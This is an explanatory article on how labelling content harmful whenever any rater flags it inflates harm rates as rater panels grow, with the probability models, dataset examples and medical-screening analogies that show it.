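# Labelling content harmful when any rater flags it: how the harm rate rises with the number of raters

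## What does it mean to label an item harmful if any rater flags it?

Developers of chatbots and content filters rely on large collections of text that someone has judged for harm. Each item in a collection may be a user's prompt to a model, the model's response, a whole conversation or a social media comment. Raters, who may be crowd workers, trained staff, outside experts or other language models, read the items and flag the ones they judge harmful. Several raters usually judge the same item, and they often disagree, so the project has to combine their votes into one label.

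Under the any-rater rule, an item counts as harmful if at least one rater flagged it. A related rule for graded judgements, the maximum-severity rule, gives the item the highest level of harm that any rater chose. Under either rule, adding a rater can raise an item's label but never lower it. The harmful-label rate, which is the share of items labelled harmful, therefore depends on how many raters judged each item as well as on the items themselves.

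### Why collect several ratings and keep one label?

A single rater may misread an item or hold an unusual view of it, and one rating per item gives no way to tell. Extra ratings expose such cases, but the meaning of a disagreement depends on the raters' task. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, in which raters apply one standard set by written guidelines, from descriptive annotation, in which they give their own opinions. In prescriptive annotation, a split vote suggests that someone made a mistake or that the guidelines have a gap, whereas in descriptive annotation it may only show that people differ.

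Three to five raters per item is common, according to Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, and dataset builders often merge the ratings before publishing. Even five raters often disagree. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, studied 9,553 Instagram comments, each graded for cyberbullying by five crowd workers. All five chose the same severity for only 4.1 percent of the comments. The set excludes comments that most raters thought harmless, which raters agree on more easily.

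An ordinary yes/no classifier learns from texts that each have one answer, so five conflicting answers have to be merged into one. *Toxic Language Detection in Social Media for Brazilian Portuguese* (Leite, Silva and colleagues, 2020) gives this as the reason for merging three volunteers' votes on each tweet. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety filters, likewise reduces its human votes on a conversation to "safe" or "unsafe" by majority. Scoring also requires a single label, because a verdict can only be marked right or wrong against a reference answer. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), which tests automated judges of model safety, uses the majority label of three experts as that reference.

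A project can also record the share of raters who flagged an item. The Jigsaw dataset of online comments does this for toxicity, so a comment that four out of five raters found toxic scores 0.8. But people who use the scores often still have to choose a rule for turning them into labels. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (Arhin, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) counted Jigsaw comments scoring 0.5 or above as offensive in order to compare the dataset with two others that use majority votes.

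### The rules, applied to one prompt

Suppose five raters see the prompt "How does cyanide stop the body from using oxygen?" Four read it as a biology question that textbooks answer. The fifth worries that the answer could help a poisoner and flags it.

Most rules for yes/no votes count the flags and compare the count with a threshold. Engineers use the same kind of rules to combine reports from many sensors. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026), a survey of that field, sets the threshold at 1 for the OR rule, n for the AND rule and ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 for a strict majority, where n is the number of reports (here, the number of raters) and the brackets round down.

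| Rule | When the item counts as harmful | Flags needed from five raters | The cyanide question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-rater | At least one rater flags it | 1 | Harmful |
| Quorum, here set at two raters | At least a set number or share of raters flag it | 2 | Not harmful |
| Majority | More than half of the raters flag it | 3 | Not harmful |
| Unanimity | Every rater flags it | 5 | Not harmful |

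Each of the other rules is a quorum rule with a particular threshold. The threshold can be a number of raters or a share of the panel. A fixed number becomes a smaller share as the panel grows, so two flags are 40 percent of a panel of five but 4 percent of a panel of fifty. *ECHO* (2025), a method for anticipating the harms of AI systems, uses a share, and normally keeps a type of harm on its list for a scenario if at least half of the annotators selected it. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) uses a number. Five judges sorted each of 6,675 prompts about malicious code into requests for code and requests for knowledge, and three matching votes settled the label. Users who want a stricter standard can require all five votes to match, but only because the dataset records the level of agreement behind each label.

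Here, a majority always means more than half of the raters. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of how dataset builders work, defines majority voting as choosing the label that at least half of the annotators assigned. The two definitions are equivalent for five raters but not for four. If four raters split two against two, both labels meet the survey's definition, so the project needs a tie-break.

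Graded votes can be combined in other ways. Suppose the raters choose among "none", "mild", "moderate" and "severe", and the one who worries about poisoners chooses "moderate". The most common vote and the median are both "none", but under the maximum-severity rule the cyanide question is a moderate harm. Averaging would require numbers for the levels, and the gap between "none" and "mild" may not equal the gap between "moderate" and "severe". *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) takes a maximum instead of a sum for this reason, although it does so over the kinds of harm in one response, not over raters.

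For yes/no votes, the any-rater rule and the maximum-severity rule always give the same label. If 0 means "harmless" and 1 means "harmful", the highest vote is 1 exactly when at least one rater votes "harmful". The same equivalence holds at each level of a longer scale. For example, an item's maximum rating is "moderate" or worse exactly when at least one rater chose "moderate" or worse.

Some panels give their members unequal weight. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a test of how chatbots handle risks to children, has three language models score each response from 1 to 5 and counts a response as unacceptable if the weighted average is 1.7 or more. One judge has 70 percent of the weight, so if it gives a 2 and the others give the lowest score, the average is exactly 1.7 and the response fails. For that judge, the scheme is close to an any-rater rule. Another judge has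 only 5 percent of the weight and almost no vote, since a response still passes if that judge gives it a 5 and the others give it the lowest score.

### Other names for the same rules

The any-rater rule has several names. *What is the ground truth?* (2021), a paper on labelling sound recordings, calls it the union, and engineers call it OR. The terms "conservative" and "liberal" are more confusing. In *Modeling Appropriate Language in Argumentation* (2023), by Ziegenbein, Lange and colleagues, three raters judged 2,191 arguments for inappropriate language. The paper's conservative combination calls an argument inappropriate if at least one rater did, so it is the any-rater rule. Its liberal combination calls an argument appropriate if at least one rater did, so an "inappropriate" label needs all three votes. But in *IR-UWB Detection and Fusion Strategies using Multiple Detector Types* (2015),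 a paper on detecting radio pulses, the conservative rule is AND, which requires every detector to agree. "Conservative" refers to caution about missing inappropriate language in the 2023 paper, and to caution about false alarms in the 2015 one. Leite and colleagues call unanimity "very restrictive", meaning that few tweets would qualify as toxic under it, but someone whose posts a filter blocks would probably use the phrase for the any-rater rule.

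Readers also need to check whether "any" refers to raters or to questions. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked each rater a list of safety questions about a chatbot conversation and counted that rater's verdict as "unsafe" if any answer was yes. This rule determines a single rater's verdict and doesn't specify how to combine the verdicts of different raters.

### What counts as inflation?

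A claim that a rule inflates the harmful-label rate needs a baseline for comparison, and there are three candidates. Suppose five raters review each of 100 prompts. Ten prompts get flags from all five raters, twenty (including the cyanide question) get a flag from exactly one, and seventy get none. Under the any-rater rule, 30 percent of the prompts are harmful.

The individual flag rate is the share of all ratings that are flags. Here it is 70 out of 500, or 14 percent. The project would label the same share of prompts harmful, on average, if it used one of the five raters, picked at random, for each prompt. Inflation measured against this rate is therefore the effect of using a panel instead of one person. When all panels are the same size, the any-rater rate is at least as high as the individual flag rate, and the two are equal only if every panel is unanimous. This inflation follows from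 arithmetic and does not imply that any label is wrong.

Majority rule gives a harm rate of 10 percent on the same votes. The 20-point gap consists of prompts that only a minority flagged, and calling it inflation assumes that the majority is the right standard. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) notes that majority voting is the usual practice for safety ratings, but also finds that most demographic groups among its raters considered some items unsafe that the majority had labelled safe. A flag from one rater in five can be a mistake or the view of a group with only one rater on the panel.

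Whether inflation is an error depends on how the any-rater rate compares with the true rate. Suppose a written policy permits all twenty of the single-flag prompts. The true rate is then 10 percent, and the any-rater rule has mislabelled all twenty, each because of one false flag. Now suppose the votes are the same, but the policy forbids fifteen of the twenty and four raters overlooked the problem each time. The true rate is then 25 percent, so the any-rater rule overestimates it by 5 points and majority rule underestimates it by 15.

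The three can differ widely in practice. DICES includes 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, each with usable ratings from 104 people. About 33 percent of the individual ratings were "unsafe". Safety experts also labelled the conversations. In 30 percent of them, the expert label was unsafe and the crowd's majority label was safe; in 4 percent, the reverse was true. If the experts are right, majority rule undercounts harm in this set by 26 points, and a rule that labels more conversations harmful could be more accurate.

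Some tasks offer no way to settle whether the experts are right. Arhin and colleagues contrast toxic text with a known error in an image dataset, where a kayak is labelled "dolphin". Anyone can see that the kayak label is wrong, but the same words can be an insult in one setting and banter in another. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) describes the problem as "whose truth is the ground truth". *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) uses separate symbols for an item's true severity and its severity as a given rater perceives it. A project's guidelines can define the true answer. If they permit textbook explanations of poisons, the flag on the cyanide question is a mistake. If the project instead asked raters how they personally felt, the flag correctly reports one person's feeling, and there is no true rate for the harmful-label rate to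 exceed.

### Flag propensity and borderline items

Five votes are a small sample, so they give only a rough estimate of an item's flag propensity, p, which is the probability that a rater drawn at random from the pool would flag it. The cyanide question's one flag out of five suggests a p of about 0.2, but only loosely, because very different values of p can produce the same result. If raters judge independently, an item with p = 0.05 draws exactly one flag from five raters about 20 percent of the time, and an item with p = 0.5 does so about 16 percent of the time. Jigsaw's toxicity scores are also estimates of p, and their quality varies a great deal, since Arhin and colleagues found comments with as few as three raters and as many as 4,936.

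Propensity depends on the item, the rater pool and the instructions. Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 Twitter posts to separate groups of 20 annotators, each with different instructions. Annotators asked whether they personally found a post hateful agreed with one another 73.9 percent of the time. Agreement was 72.5 percent among those given only a short definition and 93.7 percent among those given detailed guidelines. Two random raters disagree about an item with propensity p with probability 2p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is 0.5. So the detailed guidelines must have moved many of the posts towards a propensity of 0 or 1.

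The choice of rule hardly matters at those extremes. Nobody flags a request for a bread recipe and everybody flags a request for help with a murder, so all the rules give the same labels. The rules can give different labels to borderline items, which a sizeable minority of raters, well short of half, would flag. With p = 0.2, a large panel will almost never produce a majority of flags for the cyanide question. But the any-rater rule labels it harmful if the panel includes even one person from the fifth of the pool who would flag it, and each added rater makes that more likely.

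## How fast does the harmful-label rate rise if raters judge independently?

The probability that at least one rater flags an item is one minus the probability that none does. Suppose the cyanide question has a flag propensity of 0.2, so a rater drawn at random leaves it unflagged with probability 0.8. If a second rater judges independently, meaning that knowing the first verdict would not help anyone guess the second, the probability that neither flags it is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With five independent raters, the probability that none flags it is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so the any-rater rule labels the question harmful about 67 percent of the time.

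The same steps work for any propensity and any panel size. Each rater leaves the item unflagged with probability 1 − p, and n independent raters all do so with probability (1 − p)^n. That gives

probability of a harmful label = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If every item in a dataset has the same p, this is also the harmful-label rate to expect for the whole dataset.

| Flag propensity (p) | 1 rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters |
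|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 18.3% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 22.6% | 40.1% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 27.1% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 48.8% | 67.2% | 89.3% |

Leite and colleagues used the any-rater rule for their Brazilian tweets, with three volunteers per tweet. A tweet that one person in ten would mark as offensive had a 27 percent chance of being labelled toxic. With ten volunteers, the same tweet would have had a 65 percent chance.

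Raters could reach the 2 percent propensity in the table's top row through mistakes alone, by misreading a prompt or pressing the wrong button one time in fifty. Out of 1,000 harmless prompts, panels of five would then label about 96 harmful, and panels of ten about 183.

Panel size can also vary within one dataset. Arhin and colleagues found that comments in the Jigsaw data had between 3 and 4,936 raters each. Under the any-rater rule, a comment that one person in a thousand would flag would have a 0.3 percent chance of being labelled harmful with the smallest panel and a 99.3 percent chance with the largest.

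### Why the rise flattens

Under the any-rater rule, a new rater can change an item's label only if no earlier rater flagged it. The probability that the tenth rater flags an item after the first nine did not is p(1 − p)^9. When p is 10 percent, each rater adds nine tenths as much to the harmful-label rate as the one before. The first adds 10 percentage points, the second adds 9, the fifth adds 6.6 and the tenth adds 3.9.

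While few items have been flagged, each added rater raises the rate by almost the full p, so the rate is close to np. With p = 20 percent and ten raters, however, np is 200 percent, which is impossible for a probability. The approximation works better for small values: with p = 2 percent and five raters, it gives 10 percent, and the exact rate is 9.6 percent. It fails for larger values because np is the average number of flags per item. An item with three flags counts three times toward that average but only once toward the harmful-label rate, and items with several flags become common as panels grow.

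To find the panel size at which half of the items get a harmful label, set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.5 and solve for n:

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p)

If each rater independently has a probability p = 10 percent of flagging an item, the harmful-label rate would reach 50 percent at 6.6 raters, so it takes seven to exceed it. It takes four raters at p = 20 percent, 14 at 5 percent and 35 at 2 percent. For small p, dividing 0.7 by p gives nearly the same numbers.

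Items that few people would flag need the most raters to reach a 50 percent chance of being labelled harmful, but their harmful-label rate grows most in proportion. Going from one rater to ten multiplies the rate by about 9 when each rater has a 2 percent chance of flagging the item, and by about 4.5 when that chance is 20 percent.

### Majority rule on the same items

With five raters and p = 10 percent, majority rule labels about 0.9 percent of items harmful, against 41 percent under the any-rater rule. A majority requires at least three flags. The probability that three particular raters flag an item and the other two don't is 0.1^3 × 0.9^2, or 0.081 percent. There are ten ways to choose the three raters, so the probability of exactly three flags is 0.81 percent. The probability of four or five flags adds another 0.05 percentage points.

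Larger panels widen the gap, because the two rates move in opposite directions:

| Panel size | Any-rater, p = 10% | Majority, p = 10% | Any-rater, p = 40% | Majority, p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 2.8% | 78.4% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 0.9% | 92.2% | 31.7% |
| 9 | 61.3% | 0.1% | 99.0% | 26.7% |

This happens because the any-rater rule always needs one flag, while the majority rule needs more as the panel grows. At p = 10 percent, five raters produce half a flag on average, and a majority needs three. Fifty-one raters produce about five flags on average, but a majority needs 26. With 51 raters, the count typically varies by only about two flags, so a majority is very unlikely. As the panel grows, the share of raters who flag an item settles near p. If p is below one half, that share falls short of a majority, though the number of flags keeps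 rising and soon passes one. If p is above one half, both the any-rater and majority rates rise with panel size.

Neither rule gives the correct label for every item. Suppose the guidelines permit the cyanide question, with p = 0.2 as before. Majority rule is then right 94 percent of the time with five raters and 98 percent with nine, while the any-rater rule is wrong 67 percent and 87 percent of the time. If the guidelines forbid the question but most raters overlook the problem, so that p is still 0.2, majority rule with nine raters is wrong 98 percent of the time and the any-rater rule is right 87 percent of the time.

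The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority becomes almost certain to be correct as the group grows, if voters judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right. In *Jury theorems*, Spiekermann finds that this near-certainty disappears in almost all real applications once more realistic premises replace Condorcet's.

When there is no correct answer, a large panel that decides by majority vote mostly overrules the minority. If 30 percent of the pool considers an item unsafe, a panel of five has a 16 percent chance of labelling it harmful, and a panel of 25 has less than a 2 percent chance. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* describes majority voting as erasing such minority views. The any-rater rule preserves them, but it also labels an item harmful when a single rater flags it carelessly.

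### The same arithmetic in medicine

A patient who takes several tests has several chances of a false alarm. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) analyses the "believe-the-positive rule", which diagnoses a disease if any one of n tests is positive. Its formula uses each test's specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. If the tests err independently, the chance that a healthy person gets no false alarm is the product of the specificities. When every test has the same false-alarm rate p, this product is (1 − p)^n.

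A Canadian trial of cervical cancer screening shows this effect with two tests. In the trial, reported in *Human papillomavirus DNA versus Papanicolaou screening tests for cervical cancer* (Mayrand et al., 2007), 10,154 women had both a test for the DNA of cancer-causing viruses and a Pap test, which looks for abnormal cells. Among women without the high-grade precancerous lesions that the screening was meant to find, the false-alarm rate was 5.9 percent for the DNA test and 3.2 percent for the Pap test. It rose to 7.5 percent when a positive result on either test was counted as a positive.

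If the two tests' errors had been independent, 8.9 percent of the women without high-grade lesions (1 − 0.941 × 0.968) would have tested positive on at least one test. The actual rate was lower because the tests often raised false alarms about the same women. The published rates imply that about 1.6 percent of these women were positive on both tests, compared with the 0.2 percent expected under independence. One likely reason is that a viral infection can alter cells without causing a high-grade lesion, so both tests react to it.

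The trial also shows a reason to accept the extra false alarms. The Pap test alone detected an estimated 55.4 percent of high-grade lesions, the DNA test alone 94.6 percent, and the two together 100 percent. According to NEJM Clinician, the Pap test sent 2.9 percent of women for a closer examination of the cervix, the DNA test 6.1 percent, and the combination 7.9 percent. These referral rates correspond to harmful-label rates because they include women with and without lesions.

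Flagging content when any rater objects adds the fewest false alarms when each rater rarely makes them. Böttcher and colleagues calculate the effect of combining three coronavirus antigen tests with false-alarm rates of 0.3, 1.0 and 0 percent. Each test detects only 68 to 75 percent of infections in people with symptoms. If the tests err independently, a rule that accepts any positive result detects 97.5 percent, and its false-alarm rate is 1.3 percent, the sum of the three rates. A panel of safety raters would get a similar result if each rater had around a 1 percent chance of flagging a harmless prompt. If that chance were 10 percent, three raters would mislabel 27 percent of harmless prompts.

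Small risks also add up when the same person is tested repeatedly. White and Algeri (2023), in *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result*, apply 1 − (1 − p)^T to T rounds of screening, then combine the results for five cancers and six sexually transmitted diseases. In their data, a single mammogram has a false-alarm rate of 4.9 percent. Assuming that all results are independent, they estimate that a healthy woman who doesn't smoke, has no pregnancies and follows the US guidelines throughout her life has an 85.5 percent chance of at least one false alarm across all the tests.

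### Two assumptions that real data break

Using one value of p for a whole dataset assumes that a rater is equally likely to flag every item. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the raters' votes are independent. Neither assumption holds in real data, and the formula's answer is usually too high as a result.

The 100 prompts in the earlier example had an individual flag rate of 14 percent. Putting p = 0.14 and n = 5 into the formula gives a harmful-label rate of 53 percent. The actual rate was 30 percent, because ten of the prompts received most of the flags.

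Repeated mammograms show a similar shortfall. In *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms*, 4.1 percent of women had a false alarm at their first screening. Ten independent screenings at that rate would give 34 percent of women at least one false alarm, but the study's estimate was 18.2 percent. This is partly because the risk differs between women. Over ten screenings, it was 45.2 percent for women with a history of a breast lump and 17.2 percent for the rest.

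Votes stop being independent when one rater can see another's verdict. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009) studied 106,093 Dutch mammograms that two radiologists read in turn. The second could see the first's opinion but tried not to look at it before deciding. One radiologist alone would have referred 1.24 percent of the women for further tests. Referring every woman flagged by either radiologist would have raised this to 1.39 percent. If the second radiologist had flagged women at the same rate but independently, the referral rate would have been about 2.5 percent.

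Two radiographers, the staff who take the images, also read each mammogram, and the radiologists did not know their verdicts. Adding both radiographers to a single radiologist would have raised referrals from 1.24 to 1.96 percent, a much larger increase than from adding the second radiologist. Independent judgement may explain part of the difference, but radiographers may also flag more mammograms in general. With all four readers, the rate would have been 2.04 percent.

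Even when raters can't see each other's verdicts, the formula can overestimate how much of a whole dataset gets flagged. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) examined 99,013 mammograms that two radiologists read without seeing each other's decisions. The programme recalled a woman if either radiologist thought it necessary. The first radiologist flagged 2,928 mammograms. If the second had flagged the rest at the same rate, that would have added about 2,840, but the actual number was 612. Most mammograms give a radiologist little reason for concern, so the flags are concentrated on the few that do. Both radiologists could also see the opinion of the person who had taken the images, which may have made their verdicts more alike. Of the 612 extra recalls, 82 led to a cancer diagnosis and 530 were false alarms.

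Böttcher and colleagues use the Boole–Fréchet inequalities to bound the chance of at least one positive result. However the results depend on one another, that chance can't be lower than the highest of the separate rates or higher than their sum. If five raters each flag 10 percent of a dataset, the any-rater rule therefore labels between 10 and 50 percent of the items harmful. The rate is 10 percent if all five flag the same items, and 50 percent if no two flag the same one. If the raters vote independently and every item is equally likely to be flagged, the rate is 41 percent, near the top of that range.

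## How do differences between items and between raters change the rise?

The harm rate rises more slowly when raters tend to flag the same items. Differences between items increase this overlap, so they slow the rise. Differences between raters can slow the rise or speed it up, depending largely on whether the same people judge the whole dataset.

### Averaging over items

An item with flag propensity p escapes n independent raters with probability (1 − p)^n. When propensities vary, the expected harmful-label rate for the dataset is one minus the average of these escape probabilities:

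harmful-label rate = 1 − E[(1 − p)^n]

Here E is the average over all items. The formula with a single p averages the propensities first and then takes the power, which gives a different answer. Suppose two raters judge two prompts, one that nobody would flag and one with p = 20 percent. The average propensity is 10 percent, so the single-p formula gives 1 − 0.9^2 = 19 percent. But the first prompt never gets a flag, and the second gets at least one with probability 36 percent, so the expected rate is 18 percent.

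The single-p formula can never come out too low, because the curve (1 − p)^n is convex, meaning that it bends upwards and lies on or above each of its tangent lines. Write p̄ for the average propensity. The tangent at p̄ gives, for every item,

(1 − p)^n ≥ (1 − p̄)^n − n(1 − p̄)^(n−1) × (p − p̄)

Averaging both sides over the items removes the last term, because the differences p − p̄ average to zero, and leaves E[(1 − p)^n] ≥ (1 − p̄)^n. The share of items that no rater flags is therefore at least as large as the single-p formula predicts, so the harmful-label rate is never higher than predicted. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. The two rates are equal only if there is one rater or all items have the same propensity. Otherwise the actual rate is lower, because flags concentrate on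 the items with high propensities, and a second flag on an item doesn't change its label.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove the same inequality for language models that attempt a problem many times, counting it as solved if any attempt succeeds. In one set of records they analyse, a small model got about 27 percent of its attempts right on 500 competition mathematics problems. If the problems had all been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96 percent of them, but the model had solved only 88 percent after 256 attempts.

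### Two types of item

Suppose 80 percent of the items in a dataset are nearly harmless, with p = 2 percent, and the other 20 percent are at the upper edge of borderline, with p = 45 percent. The average propensity is then 10.6 percent.

| Panel size | Nearly harmless items labelled harmful | Borderline items labelled harmful | Whole dataset | Rate predicted from the average p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
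| 1 | 2% | 45% | 11% | 11% |
| 3 | 6% | 83% | 21% | 29% |
| 5 | 10% | 95% | 27% | 43% |
| 10 | 18% | 99.7% | 35% | 67% |
| 50 | 64% | 100% | 71% | 99.6% |

With five raters, 95 percent of the borderline items already have a harmful label, so more raters can add very little. The share of nearly harmless items labelled harmful rises slowly but keeps rising as raters are added. The fourth rater adds about 1.5 percentage points to the overall rate from each type. The tenth adds 1.3 points from the nearly harmless items and 0.04 from the borderline ones.

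As panels grow, nearly harmless items therefore make up more of the harmful labels. Their share is 29 percent with five raters, 42 percent with ten and 72 percent with fifty. If a filter were trained on the fifty-rater labels, most of its harmful examples would be items that 98 percent of raters consider fine.

### What happens with unlimited raters?

As n grows, (1 − p)^n shrinks towards zero for every item with a propensity above zero. With unlimited raters, the any-rater rule would label as harmful every item that anyone in the rater population would ever flag. The harm rate therefore rises towards 1 − π₀, where π₀ is the share of items with zero propensity.

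In the two-type example π₀ is zero, so the limit is 100 percent, although it takes 217 raters to reach 99 percent. Accidental flags have the same effect in real data. If raters press the wrong button once in a thousand ratings, even a bread recipe has a propensity of 0.1 percent, and panels of about 693 raters would label half of all bread recipes harmful. No project uses panels that large for every item, but the any-rater rate doesn't level off at the true rate, so a project can't find the true rate by adding raters until the labels stop changing.

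Under majority rule, the harm rate does level off as raters are added, at the share of items with a propensity above one half. That share is zero in the two-type example. In the mathematics records, Bay and Yearick put the corresponding share of problems at 20 percent, compared with the 88 percent that had at least one correct attempt.

### A model with a range of propensities

Real propensities take many values, and the beta distribution is a common way to describe them. It has two positive parameters, a and b, and an average of a/(a + b). When a is small, most items have propensities close to zero. When both parameters are below one, propensities cluster near zero and one, so most items are either plainly harmless or plainly harmful.

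If the propensities follow a beta distribution and raters judge each item independently, the number of flags per item follows a beta-binomial distribution. The harmful-label rate is then one minus a product of n fractions, one for each k from 0 to n − 1:

harmful-label rate = 1 − ∏ (b + k)/(a + b + k)

Each fraction is the probability that the next rater leaves an item unflagged after the first k raters have all done so. The fractions rise towards one because an item that several raters have left unflagged probably has a low propensity. If a = 1 and b = 9, for example, the average propensity is 10 percent and the fractions are 9/10, 10/11, 11/12 and so on. Most of the numbers cancel when the fractions are multiplied, so the harm rate is n/(n + 9), which is 36 percent for five raters and 53 percent for ten. If every item had a propensity of 10 percent, the rates would be 41 and 65 percent.

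The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike two votes on the same item are than two votes on different items. It is 0 when knowing one rater's vote on an item doesn't help predict another's, and 1 when every panel is unanimous. In the beta-binomial model, ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). If one rater has flagged an item, a second rater also flags it with probability p̄ + ρ(1 − p̄). In the two-type example, ρ = 0.31, so a second rater flags 10.6 percent of all items but 39 percent of those the first rater flagged.

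The table gives the beta-binomial harmful-label rate when the average propensity is 10 percent:

| Intraclass correlation (ρ) | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters | 50 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical items) | 27% | 41% | 65% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 35% | 52% | 83% |
| 0.3 | 21% | 27% | 36% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 21% | 26% | 37% |

For large panels, the unflagged share falls roughly in proportion to n^(−a). *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives the same relationship for models' repeated attempts at problems. With identical items, each halving of the unflagged share takes the same number of extra raters. In the row with ρ = 0.3, each halving takes a panel about twenty times as large as the one before.

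The average and ρ determine the rate exactly for two raters but not for larger panels. For five raters, a beta distribution with the same average and ρ as the two-type example gives 28.1 percent, close to that example's 26.7 percent. For fifty raters, it gives 55.5 percent instead of 70.9 percent, because it gives many items a flag probability far below 2 percent. A few votes per item provide very little information about probabilities that low, so two models that fit a small panel equally well can give different rates for a large one. How well the beta-binomial fits real flag counts has to be checked against data.

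### How much do raters differ in strictness?

So far p has been an average over the rater pool. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, distinguish between an item's difficulty, the rater's lasting tendencies, and temporary influences such as fatigue or distraction. They find evidence of all three in a dataset of judgements about how pairs of sentences relate.

Raters' lasting tendencies are large enough to measure. Several studies of hate speech use a Rasch model, which places comments and raters on one scale. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses a version in which the log-odds that a rater picks the more hateful of two adjacent answers equal the comment's score minus the sum of the question's difficulty, the rater's "severity" and a threshold for the answer. Severity here means reluctance to flag, so a strict rater, who flags readily, has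 a low severity. Lowering severity by one unit multiplies the odds of the more hateful answer by about 2.7. On a yes/no question, that would raise a 10 percent chance of a flag to 23 percent and a 50 percent chance to 73 percent.

The comments come from a corpus in which 11,143 people labelled 50,070 comments. An earlier analysis, *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), estimated rater severity with a reliability of 94 percent, so nearly all the variation in the estimates reflects real differences between raters. Sachdeva and Boudol placed nine language models on the human scale, and all nine flagged more readily than the median person. Across a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less readily. A project that replaces people with one of the nine models should therefore expect a higher flag propensity on similar comments,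 even with the same number of raters.

A single severity number per rater may not be enough, though. The nine models were especially ready to call a comment hate speech, but they were generally more reluctant than their overall severity predicted to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), human reviewers scored recordings of an AI agent. Changes between fortnightly batches explained 1.4 percent of the variance in scores, and adding the reviewers' identities raised this to 16.2 percent. Reviewers hardly differed on events, such as whether the video froze, but they did differ on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and judgements of harm are often matters of degree too.

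### New raters for each item, or one fixed panel?

Suppose one rater in ten is very strict and flags half of a large set of harmless prompts, while the rest flag 1 percent. The average propensity to flag is 5.9 percent. If a project draws five new raters for each prompt, the expected harmful-label rate is 1 − 0.941^5, or 26 percent, and the rate in a large dataset will be close to that. The mix of strict and lenient raters affects this rate only through the average, because every vote comes from a new random draw.

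Now suppose the project draws five raters once and gives them every prompt. The expected rate is still 26 percent, but no actual panel comes near it:

| Very strict raters on the fixed panel | Share of panels | Harmless prompts labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 5% |
| One | 33% | 52% |
| Two or more | 8% | 76% or more |

Averaged over many possible fixed panels, the harm rate grows just as it does when each prompt gets new raters. With a single fixed panel, the rate rises slowly until a strict rater joins, then jumps. After that, it rises more slowly than it would have without the jump, because fewer unflagged prompts remain.

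Aroyo and colleagues describe both designs in the DICES dataset. Every rater judged all 350 conversations in one part of it, while each rater judged only a subset of the 990 conversations in another. A third design gives each batch of items to a different group of raters, so a strict rater affects a whole batch. Pandita and colleagues simulated comparisons between two models using a dataset of social media comments labelled in batches of 20. Detecting a difference in accuracy took 2,500 ratings when the simulation accounted for which raters shared a batch, but 500 appeared to be enough when it did not. Their accuracy measure uses the most common vote. The any-rater rule is more exposed to the same problem, because one strict rater is enough to get an item labelled harmful.

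### One very strict rater who sees everything

A fixed panel labels at least as many items harmful as its strictest member flags. How much higher the panel's rate is depends on how many items the other members flag that the strictest one does not.

If raters flag independently and each rater is as likely to flag one item as another, differences between their flag rates raise the panel's harm rate for a given average. Five raters who each flag 10 percent of items produce a harm rate of 41 percent. If one flags 40 percent and the other four flag 2.5 percent each, the average is still 10 percent but the harm rate is 46 percent. If raters instead agree on which items are worse and differ only in how strict they are, the strictest rater's flags include everyone else's, so the panel's harm rate equals that rater's flag rate. Adding a rater then raises the harm rate only if the new rater is stricter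 than everyone already on the panel.

One strict rater can set a high minimum for the any-rater harm rate. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists each scored the same 360 AI responses to mental health prompts from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors. On one factor, whether the response made the limits of an AI clear, one psychiatrist gave 92 percent of the responses a 2, while another used only 3, 4 and 5. If a project counted a score of 2 or lower as a flag, the any-rater rule would label at least 92 percent of the responses harmful on this factor, and the other two psychiatrists could add at most 8 percentage points.

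In an interview, the strict psychiatrist explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A colleague thought it enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. The any-rater rule applies the stricter view to nearly every response, whereas under a majority vote the label would depend on which view the third psychiatrist happened to hold.

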